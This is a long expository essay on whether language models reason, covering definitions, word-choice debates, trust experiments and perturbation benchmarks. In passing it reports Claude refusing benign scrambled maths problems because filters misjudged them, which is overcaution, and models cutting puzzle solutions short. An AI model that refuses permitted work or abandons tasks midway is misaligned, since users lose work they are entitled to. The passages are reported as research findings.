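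A model that answers the same question many times has a most frequent answer, but Broome doesn't think this is enough for reasoning. The answer must also seem right to the person reasoning, which involves recognizing that it might be wrong and that checking it makes sense. He says that seeming right needn't be a feeling. An agent that reruns the tests after every edit behaves as though checking makes sense, but a skeptic can deny that it recognizes anything.

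### Whether every network passes

The opposite worry is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. In an appendix, Lawrence and Maasch apply it to a very simple next-token predictor that uses only the previous word. If "cat" appears 100 times in its training text and "sat" follows it 30 times, the program gives "sat" a probability of 30/100. If no other word is more probable, it writes "sat", then predicts the next word the same way. Its rules are to calculate the probabilities with set formulas and pick the most probable word. Its latest belief is the latest word. Since it applies the rules exactly, the process is valid, even if the finished text is false. Lawrence and Maasch describe large language models as a more complex case of the same thing.

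A modern network seems to pass in the same way. After training, its fixed parameters determine a function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token. If the rules are this function and the procedure for picking a token, the system obtains every token by applying them exactly. The appendix also describes a program that answers "4" to every question, which Lawrence and Maasch agree meets the standard "vacuously". Block's machine would meet it too, because finding a recorded conversation and typing the next line is a rule, and the machine never misapplies it. So a system that only looks things up can satisfy a definition meant to separate reasoning from memorization.

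Lawrence and Maasch deliberately include trivial cases in their definition. To deal with these, they expect researchers to state the beliefs, evidence and rules in each case, and their checklist for papers on reasoning includes a useful process that goes beyond a model's standard operation. This guidance is reasonable, but it means that the definition can't be used to judge a model until somebody chooses the rules. The model reasons validly if the rules are formulas for probabilities, but if the rule is modus ponens, applied to statements about forms and dates, the model may only approximate it, and would then be a zombie. Both descriptions can be true of the same model during the same task, so two researchers could disagree about whether it reasons while agreeing on every number it computes.

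Once researchers agree on the rules, they still face the substantive question of whether the model really applies modus ponens to forms and dates. The definition is most useful when researchers pick rules at this level. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. A person can answer this without training on that specific topic by combining separate pieces of knowledge, such as when Aristotle lived and when people invented coffee machines. The paper presumes that recent language models also answer by chaining rules that they learned separately, and counts this as reasoning.

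Philosophers can also exclude trivial cases by requiring mental states. *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023) points out that moving the beads of an abacus may carry out a sum, but isn't an inference, because the beads aren't mental states. This requirement would also exclude the program that always answers "4", but it would bring back the dispute over whether models have beliefs, which a definition in terms of stored conclusions avoids.

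### The reply that only performance matters

Lawrence and Maasch consider the objection that if a system keeps scoring well, how it does so hardly matters. They partly agree, since a system that only appears to reason is good enough for some purposes. But any test covers a limited number of cases, and a system that does well on them may fail when conditions change, when something rare happens, or when someone deliberately tries to fool it. They are most concerned about uses such as medicine and policing, where such failures do serious harm.

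The date job supports their point about tests, since the function passed all of them and still misread 132 dates a year. Validity alone wouldn't have helped, because an agent that applied the rule "read the month first" exactly would have misread the same dates. The benefit would have been that people could inspect the rule. Lawrence and Maasch regard a system's rules as the explanation of its conclusions, and an employee who saw this rule written down could have objected to it before anyone used the function.

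They also argue that since only valid steps can be sound, any field that needs externally correct results needs a guarantee of validity. This goes too far, because an invalid process can produce a correct answer, and people can sometimes check the answer without knowing anything about the process. A proof that Lean has accepted is correct even if the model found it by a method that nobody would call reasoning. The process matters more where no complete check exists, as with a medical recommendation whose effects will take years to appear.

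### Language models as Markov chains

Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, argues more directly in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) that language models don't reason. He starts from definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns each possible input a probability distribution over possible outputs. Here the input is the text so far, up to a maximum number of tokens, and the output is the next token.

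Generating text with such a kernel is a Markov process, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the system reached it. For example, a model that receives "The cat" and adds "sat" is then in the same state as a model that received "The cat sat" from the start.

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a kernel's behavior resembles logical reasoning. The first is stability under rewording. If t(x) rewords the text x without changing its logic, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most a small number ε. He uses the total variation distance, which for a finite vocabulary is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. The second is respect for a rule of inference, such as modus ponens. If y follows from x by the rule, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ for a small δ, and this should remain true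 after rewording.

Suppose a prompt says that a form is Danish and that Danish forms put the day first, and ends "so the month in 03/04/2026 is". The reworded prompt gives the same two facts in the opposite order. A model might assign these probabilities:

| Next token | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| March | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
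| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the probability of each other token is also unchanged, the distance is (0.07 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.07, so ε must be at least 0.07. The lower probability of the correct answer is 0.90, so δ must be at least 0.10. A perfectly logical model would have ε = δ = 0.

These measures make the dispute more precise, but they need care. A model that writes intermediate tokens may give "April" almost no probability as the next token and still reach it every time, so a researcher would have to measure its final answers. The errors also depend on how the software picks tokens. This model gets the reworded question wrong 10% of the time if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but it outputs "April" every time if the software always picks the most probable token. The same parameters could therefore pass or fail the requirement that a system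 apply its rules exactly, depending on a setting in the surrounding software.

### Whether a Markov chain can reason

Describing a system as a Markov chain doesn't show that it can't reason. A program that runs in finite memory on a fixed input is also a Markov chain, since its next state depends only on what is in memory now. This includes theorem provers, which are logical and systematic. The modus ponens program also fits the description, because each of its states depends only on the previous state and any new evidence. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly allow reasoning of this kind, as long as the current state contains everything needed for the next step.

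The description also doesn't show how a model calculates its probabilities. A table of probabilities for every possible input would be impossibly large, like Block's, so the model has to calculate them from its parameters for each input. The two sides disagree about whether this calculation is anything like inference. Concluding from the kernel alone that it isn't would be the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified.

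Højer's better argument is about training. A model learns to match the probabilities in its training text, and nothing in this objective forces it to be consistent or to follow modus ponens. Any logic in its output is a regularity picked up from the data. He is right that there is no guarantee, but his argument is about learning to match text, and he only briefly mentions reinforcement learning, which can reward correct results instead. Such training can make ε and δ smaller without making them zero.

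People aren't guaranteed to be consistent either, so lacking that guarantee can't be enough to show that something doesn't reason. The size of the errors seems more relevant, but Højer doesn't think small errors would settle the matter. He writes that the measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. A model with tiny values of ε and δ on every kind of problem would still not reason in his sense, because its logic would come from data rather than from its design. Lawrence and Maasch disagree with him, since they count learned rules as rules. No measurement of the model's behavior could settle this disagreement, because it is about where a reasoner's logic has to come from.

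### Saying "inference" instead

Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference" in almost every statement about language models. In statistics, inference means generalizing from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. He prefers the word because it is well defined in these fields and doesn't suggest human psychology.

The word "inference" suggests psychology to philosophers. Boghossian defines inference as reasoning with beliefs, so a philosopher could read "the model performs inference" as a stronger claim than Højer intends. Broome, however, uses the word for a relation between propositions, which can hold even if nobody thinks of them. Gottlieb and colleagues note that engineers call a model's generation of text "inference", but leave open whether it really is inference.

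The new word also leaves the original question unanswered. Højer wants future research to produce models capable of "logical inference", so he still needs to distinguish logical inference from other kinds. A reader who wanted to know whether models reason can now ask whether the models' inference is logical, and would look for the same evidence.

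## Whether anything depends on the choice of word

Højer wants researchers to say "inference" instead of "reasoning", and Kambhampati and colleagues want "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning traces". These changes are worth making only if the choice of word affects something else. The computer scientists Alan Turing and Edsger Dijkstra came close to saying that it doesn't, and people who hold that view can cite them.

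### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" and replaced the question within a paragraph. To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he defined them by ordinary usage, he would have to settle the question by opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

Turing's replacement question is about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. People can find out by playing the game many times, without agreeing on what "think" means.

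Later in the paper, Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and makes two predictions, one about machines and one about language. He predicts that in about fifty years a computer will play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also predicts that by the end of the century people will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Either prediction could have come true without the other. The second still hasn't come true in 2026, because anyone who says that a language model thinks can expect to be contradicted.

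Turing didn't offer the game as a definition of thinking, since he accepted that a machine might do something that deserves the name but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game, so only success would be very informative. He also admitted that he couldn't abandon the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new one was a suitable substitute. One of them, Professor Jefferson, had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that consciousness is mysterious, but that nobody has to solve the mystery before answering the question about the game. The game therefore doesn't settle whether a machine feels anything.

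He had no such difficulty with "programming", which he said usually means constructing tables of instructions for a machine. He expected machines to help write their own programs in the near future. By his definition, the agent in the date job programmed.

### Dijkstra's submarine

In *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address in Austin, Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The remark is one clause in a complaint that the field's founders, including Turing, had confused everybody about what computing was. Dijkstra gave no argument for it before changing the subject.

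Engineers know how fast a submarine can travel and how deep it can dive. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, although they do say that airplanes fly. If they started saying so, no navy would learn anything about its submarines or have a reason to change its plans.

Dismissing the question as verbal works for submarines because everybody already agrees on what they do. The manager and the engineer in the date job also agree on what the agent does. But many people who argue about whether AI can program also disagree about what it will do, such as whether an agent will respect the design of a large codebase. Ending that argument by mentioning submarines dismisses a factual question along with the verbal one.

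Dijkstra also thought that words could do harm. In the same talk, he accused the computer industry of misleading the public, citing a company that advertised "Thought Processors". He believed that such claims created false expectations, which drew research toward problems that science couldn't solve. In a later talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he complained that people plan for tomorrow in "yesterday's vocabulary", whose words don't quite fit. These complaints are compatible with his remark about submarines, because the word "thought" may be useless for finding out what a machine does and still change what customers expect when they buy it.

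### Arguing about how to use a word

Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are making for a party. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't at all. They agree on how the chili tastes, so their dispute is verbal by Chalmers's definition. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen calls a dish spicy, so the word they settle on will affect what the guests eat.

The example comes from Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), which calls this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker argues for their preferred use of a word by using it that way, without openly discussing the word. The speakers may not realize they are doing this.

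Some disputes about usage are simpler than Oscar and Callie's. Suppose a visitor who can see the physicist Richard Feynman across the room asks what counts as tall around here, and a local answers, "Feynman is tall." If another local objects, the two disagree about how people in the area already use "tall," and they could settle it by listening to more of them. Oscar and Callie, who have no existing standard to report, are deciding what the standard will be.

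Two people can disagree even when each sentence is true in its speaker's sense. According to Plunkett and Sundell, people disagree when they accept things that make incompatible demands on them. Oscar accepts that he and Callie should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie accepts that they shouldn't. They share a kitchen and can't do both. Plunkett and Sundell also discuss an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, between people who know all about his speed and his victories. This is closer to the dispute about programming because "athlete", unlike "spicy", doesn't need the context to set a threshold.

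The manager and the engineer could be negotiating in the same way. Perhaps the manager says that the agent programmed because she wants the company to hire fewer programmers, and the engineer denies it because he wants to keep someone on staff who would ask about the date order. They would then have a substantive dispute about staffing as well as a verbal dispute about the agent, and would probably make more progress by arguing about staffing directly.

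The philosopher Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two examples suggest why she may be right. Two managers can disagree about whether to lay off programmers while using every word in the same way. And two colleagues can negotiate whether "next Friday" means this week or next week without disagreeing about anything they value. So showing that people are negotiating over a word doesn't show that something important is at stake. One also has to find out what would change if either of them won.

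A great deal can depend on how a word is used, as with Chalmers's examples of "torture" and "terrorism". If a community counts an act as torture, its attitude toward the act may change drastically, so what it ought to count as torture is a serious practical question. This is true even though a philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture" and treat the question of whether the act falls under it as verbal. Chalmers reserves the phrase "mere verbal dispute" for cases where nothing important depends on usage.

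Laws and contracts can give an ordinary word this kind of importance. Suppose the company in the date job promised a client that "only our own employees will do the programming". If programming means preparing the operations that the computer runs, the agent did it and the company has broken its promise. If it means getting a computer to do what one wants, the employee did it through the agent and the company has kept its promise. A judge who knew every detail of the session would still have to decide what the word means in this contract, and one side would lose money.

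### Whether human-like words make people trust AI more

Critics worry that describing AI with words such as "thinking" makes people rely on it too much. This is a prediction about people's behavior, so experiments can test it.

The largest recent test is about descriptions of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) made two versions of published articles about language models and recommendation systems. One version of a passage says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version. A further group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, so the team could check that reading could change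 opinions at all. After the team excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained.

The warnings sharply changed some opinions. Readers took a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The choice between human-like and plain wording made little or no difference. When the team combined the data on the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

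This is good evidence that human-like wording doesn't quickly change people's general opinions of AI. But participants read about AI for only one session and never had to decide whether to accept an answer from it. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could add up over years of exposure.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 participants each ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. One group first saw a panel that displayed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds, as a statement that it aimed to give expert, evidence-based guidance. A second group saw a statement about empathy, and a third saw no panel. The chatbot followed the same instructions for giving advice in every group.

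The statement about expertise raised the average rating for "understanding and trust" to 72 out of 100, from 62 without a panel. The statement about empathy had no significant effect on this rating, and neither statement significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed. The rating is a weak measure of trust, because three of its four questions are about whether the chatbot understood the user. People who saw a panel also had to wait for it, and some said they liked that the chatbot seemed to take its time. So the statement about expertise, the delay, or the appearance of thinking could have caused the increase.

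Neither experiment shows whether people accept more wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati measured this directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

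| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's intermediate tokens | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of those tokens | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, participants who saw the tokens accepted many more right answers than those who didn't, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the tokens lead users to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Nor do they support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the experiment as evidence that people who see the tokens become more likely to accept wrong answers. "False trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% without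 the tokens and 41.9% with them. They suggest that it was high without the tokens because those participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without help. If so, the tokens provided some of that help.

The experiment is too small to rule out harm. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around 14 percentage points. The increase in accepted right answers is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The most worrying result is that people who found the tokens helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. People who found the tokens unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But participants sorted themselves into these groups, so the difference may come from the questions or the people.

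In an experiment described in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust the model even when its explanation contained errors, and those who trusted it more noticed fewer errors.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the word "reasoning" or "thinking" on a chatbot's screen. To do that, researchers could show everyone the same answers and intermediate tokens, under the heading "Reasoning" for half of them and "Intermediate text" for the rest, and compare how many right and wrong answers each half accepted. Until someone reports such a test, the fear that the label itself causes overreliance is plausible but unproven. The evidence that the content of the text matters is stronger. In the date job, for example, the employee might have caught the mistake under either heading if the text had included the line "assume the month comes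 first".

### Credit and responsibility

If people call the agent the programmer, they might also hold it responsible for the 132 misread dates a year and blame the company too little. Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like wording has a similar effect. Participants read about harms involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the system's developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility. For both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of human-like wording on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, it was inconclusive for the user and the AI. The result is some reassurance, although the texts didn't call an AI a programmer.

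In copyright law, the important word is "author". Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture in the United States with his machine as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The same requirement applies to computer programs. In January 2025 guidance, the US Copyright Office said that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. People can still hold copyright in what they add, such as creative changes to the generated material.

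Under these rules, the agent isn't the author of the date function, even if everyone agrees that the agent programmed it. The employee probably isn't the author either, because they typed one short request and changed nothing. If the employee had rewritten half of the function, they might be the author of that half. Authorship depends on what each of them contributed and on how the law uses "author", so winning an argument about "programming" wouldn't help the company.

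The law's use of "author" is open to the kind of negotiation that Plunkett and Sundell describe. A company that wants to own generated code has a reason to argue for a broader use, and a competitor that wants to copy the code has a reason to resist, even if the two agree completely about how the agent works.

### Professional standing

Programmers have an interest in what counts as programming because their status and pay partly depend on it. Dijkstra complained in 1984 that the public confuses composing a symphony with writing its score, and he thought that people who see programming as writing down code similarly overlook most of the work. He also mocked the new field of "software engineering", which he said had adopted the goal of "How to program if you cannot." He was attacking the standing of people who called themselves engineers, and no fact about their software could have settled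 the dispute.

Confusion about the word can also lead to bad decisions. An executive might argue that AI now does the programming, that companies employ programmers to do the programming, and that the company therefore no longer needs them. The first statement may be true in the narrow sense of "programming", but the second is true only in the broad sense, which includes deciding what the software should do. The conclusion doesn't follow unless AI also does the programming in the broad sense, and whether it does is a substantive question.

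Dijkstra describes an earlier version of this mistake. He recalled that the language COBOL was meant to do away with programmers by letting ordinary people read and write programs in something close to English. Fifteen years later, by his figure, COBOL occupied 80% of the world's programmers. This fits O'Reilly's history of programming tools, though a coding agent does far more of the work than COBOL did.

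### Whether "thinking" misleads researchers

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that calling intermediate tokens "thinking" has led researchers into unproductive work, though they accept that some human-like language is a harmless metaphor.

One of their examples is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate tokens. To make the text easier to read, DeepSeek added a costly stage of training on selected English examples when it built R1. Kambhampati and colleagues say this made R1's answers less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of the tokens. They think the tokens are there to help the model, so developers should train models only for accurate answers, even if the tokens no longer look like language.

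The length of a model's output is another example. If the tokens are thoughts, a model that writes more of them seems to be thinking harder. DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1's output during training as a sign that it was learning to reason. Other researchers then shortened the output and presented that as learning to reason efficiently. Kambhampati and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the growth. The training method spreads the reward for an attempt evenly over its tokens, so a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is 0.01 per token in a 100-token attempt but 0.001 in a 1,000-token attempt. Because each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less, training can make the model's output longer without making it better.

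They also criticize DeepSeek for drawing attention to an "aha moment", in which R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. They object that the next step of the computation differs from the previous one only because the text now contains one more token. This is true but doesn't prove much, because it is also true when the new token is a calculated result that the model needs later. Researchers have to test whether a particular token makes a difference.

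Most of this argument is about facts, which a new name wouldn't settle. Kambhampati and colleagues say their main question is whether a model's intermediate tokens lead to the answer in any logical way, not whether they resemble human reasoning. They cite experiments in which models trained on irrelevant intermediate tokens still gave accurate answers. They exempt tool calls because a command that an agent runs has a meaning outside the model. A researcher who knew all this could say "thinking" and still avoid every mistake on their list.

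Kambhampati and colleagues have less evidence for their claim that the word itself caused the mistakes. They list projects they consider misguided, but nobody has compared researchers who use different words. Researchers also have other reasons for pursuing some of these projects. As Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, a group of researchers has publicly asked AI companies to keep the tokens readable so that people can monitor the models. Someone can want this while believing that the tokens are an imperfect record. If developers replaced readable tokens with unreadable ones, they might gain some accuracy, but people would lose a possible source of warnings. This disagreement is about priorities, and it would remain whatever the tokens were called.

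People who want to keep the familiar words can reply that readers learn a word's limits. In his paper, Turing had to explain digital computers by comparing them to a "human computer", a person who follows fixed rules and does calculations on paper. The word now refers to the machine, and nobody takes it to imply a person working on paper. Familiar words also save time, because a reader can guess what a "reasoning model" is for, whereas "a model that generates intermediate tokens" needs an explanation. Researchers can also state the limits themselves. Cox and colleagues use both "thinking" and "reasoning", but say in a footnote that neither term implies human-like logic.

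This reply is convincing for "computer" because people now agree on what computers do. The limits of "reasoning" are harder to learn because researchers still disagree about how models reach their answers. Someone who sees "Thinking…" on a chatbot's screen also gets no definition of the word. The familiar words are fairly safe in a paper that defines them, but a company that uses them in a product should test what its users take them to mean.

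### What remains to settle

The manager and the engineer agree on what the agent does, but they still have to decide who will check its assumptions and who will answer to customers whose dates it gets wrong. They can discuss both without the word "programming". Their agreement about the agent doesn't settle how to use the word in contracts and job titles, because that depends on what they want those documents to achieve.

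People who agree about how a system behaves may still disagree about whether it is conscious, but the company doesn't need to settle that question to decide who should ask the customers how they write their dates.

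## What experiments show about how models reach their answers

The main factual disagreement about reasoning is whether a model's correct answers come from a process that also works on new cases, and better names wouldn't settle it. A pupil who has only memorized the multiplication tables will probably get 17 × 28 wrong. Researchers look for similar failures in models by altering problems or making them longer, changing the text a model writes before its answer, and editing the numbers inside the model while it runs.

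### Altered school problems

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 grade-school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers use it so widely to compare models that its questions may have ended up in training data. To find out whether models could do more than repeat what they had seen, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates. For example, suppose Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 away, which leaves 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. A template keeps the story but lets software change the name and numbers and calculate the new answer. The team, mostly at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem and gave them to 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

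"GSM-Symbolic" uses a process definition of reasoning, on which an agent reasons if it takes logical steps toward a "novel" goal. The goal must be novel so that memorized solutions and imitated steps don't count. A model that reasons in this sense should do about equally well on every version of a problem, but many of the models tested didn't. Across 50 versions of the test, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Changing the names in a problem affected accuracy less than changing the numbers, and adding clauses that made the problem longer lowered accuracy further.

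The largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that three of Ana's pencils were shorter than the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data.

Their main result was weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models. There are only 100 original problems, so a model that gets 85 of them right has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, and a drop of that size may be due to chance. Fifty versions of one problem also provide less information than 50 separate problems would. After accounting for both issues, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only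 8 of the 20 models.

The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Even when a model correctly sets up a multiplication, it is more likely to get 47 × 83 wrong than 4 × 6. Controlling for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried.

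A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is unaffected, and they didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, which had lowered accuracy the most. But in the original experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell when the names and numbers changed, which was already evidence against a sweeping conclusion.

### Newer tests of altered problems

By 2026, the strongest models had largely stopped making this kind of mistake. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of alteration, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. They did much worse on questions with impossible premises. If Ana has 24 pencils and gives away 30, for instance, a model should point out the problem instead of calculating how many she has left.

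This failure matters more than a multiplication error to anyone who defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, because the question itself contains enough information to show that it makes no sense. The agent in the date job failed similarly when it didn't ask about the date order.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of problems from the AIME, a high school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics the same. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text in a grid so that it ran down one column and up the next. A person with enough time could undo any of these changes by hand, and where a change needed explaining, the prompt told the model how to undo it.

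Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. An outcome definition that counts refusals as wrong answers would put Claude level with Nemotron-7B, even though the refusals provide almost no evidence of how well Claude does mathematics.

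The open models' scores are also hard to interpret. The models did worst when a change broke words into separate letters. Models read tokens, which usually stand for longer pieces of text, so they may have failed at reading the problem rather than at solving it. The team also counted an attempt as a failure if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. All the models did relatively well when the prompt instead gave words new meanings, for example by stating that "most" meant "least". Applying an unfamiliar definition throughout a problem is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning than unscrambling letters is.

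Even the best models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The two instructions are equally simple, and a system that followed them exactly would do equally well on both. Højer proposed measuring this kind of stability.

This test can't rule out recall. Scrambling the text leaves the answers unchanged, so a model that recognizes a published competition problem could remember its answer. GSM-Symbolic avoids this weakness because changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the answer.

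Ordinary typing errors can also lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean questions with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes intermediate tokens before answering. When the questions contained simulated keyboard slips, its accuracy in thinking mode fell by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption. This may happen because the model copies a misread word into its intermediate tokens and then builds on it. The same model lost only 3% in Golikov and colleagues' test, where the prompt explained what had happened to the text.

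*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that on GSM-Symbolic's problems, the method in which the model wrote code for a computer to run was the least robust to changes. A computer doesn't lose its place in a calculation, but the model could already do school arithmetic reliably in text, so it gained little from running code. When the model misunderstood a problem, it wrote the wrong program, and the computer ran it as written. The date function has the same weakness, since it misreads 03/04/2026 the same way every time.

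### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested models on puzzles that the researchers could make harder without changing the rules. The Apple team, which included four of the six researchers who wrote GSM-Symbolic, distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. This could mean that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

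Their best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player first moves the top N − 1 disks out of the way, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, this gives

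M(N) = 2 · M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

and therefore M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, as the table shows. Its last column assumes 10 tokens per move, an estimate from one of the paper's critics.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

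The team tested models that write intermediate tokens, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For R1 and Claude, they also tested counterparts that answer directly. They analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better. On harder ones, the models that wrote intermediate tokens did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks.

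More surprisingly, a model began to write fewer intermediate tokens as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty left. It also failed at about the same size when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle and the model only had to carry it out. This second failure is a serious problem for the claim that these models reasoned in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, which requires a system to apply its rules exactly.

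### Output length and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says was mostly written by Claude Opus. It objects that some solutions were too long to write down. This is correct for 13 or more disks, which need over 64,000 tokens, but the models failed at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. A later version accepts this and argues instead that models choose to stop early, quoting one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

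Cutting the list of moves short to save space explains some failures but not the typical one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper, and pointed out that models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Cutting a list short doesn't explain an illegal move earlier in it.

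Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lambert's objection about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing the puzzle. The team used one model and ran only ten attempts at each size, but the result makes it unlikely that output length was the main cause of the failures, so Lambert's objection is right only for the largest puzzles.

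A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without its method breaking down. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks. If it had the same chance of error at every move, it got each move right about 99.3% of the time, because 0.9933²⁵⁵ is about 0.18. The same per-move accuracy would give a success rate of about 43% with seven disks and only 3% with nine.

The calculation doesn't explain all the results. Claude made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If its error rate were constant, the first error would come at the same move on average in both cases. R1 also did no better when the software always picked the most probable token, so random choices weren't the only source of its errors.

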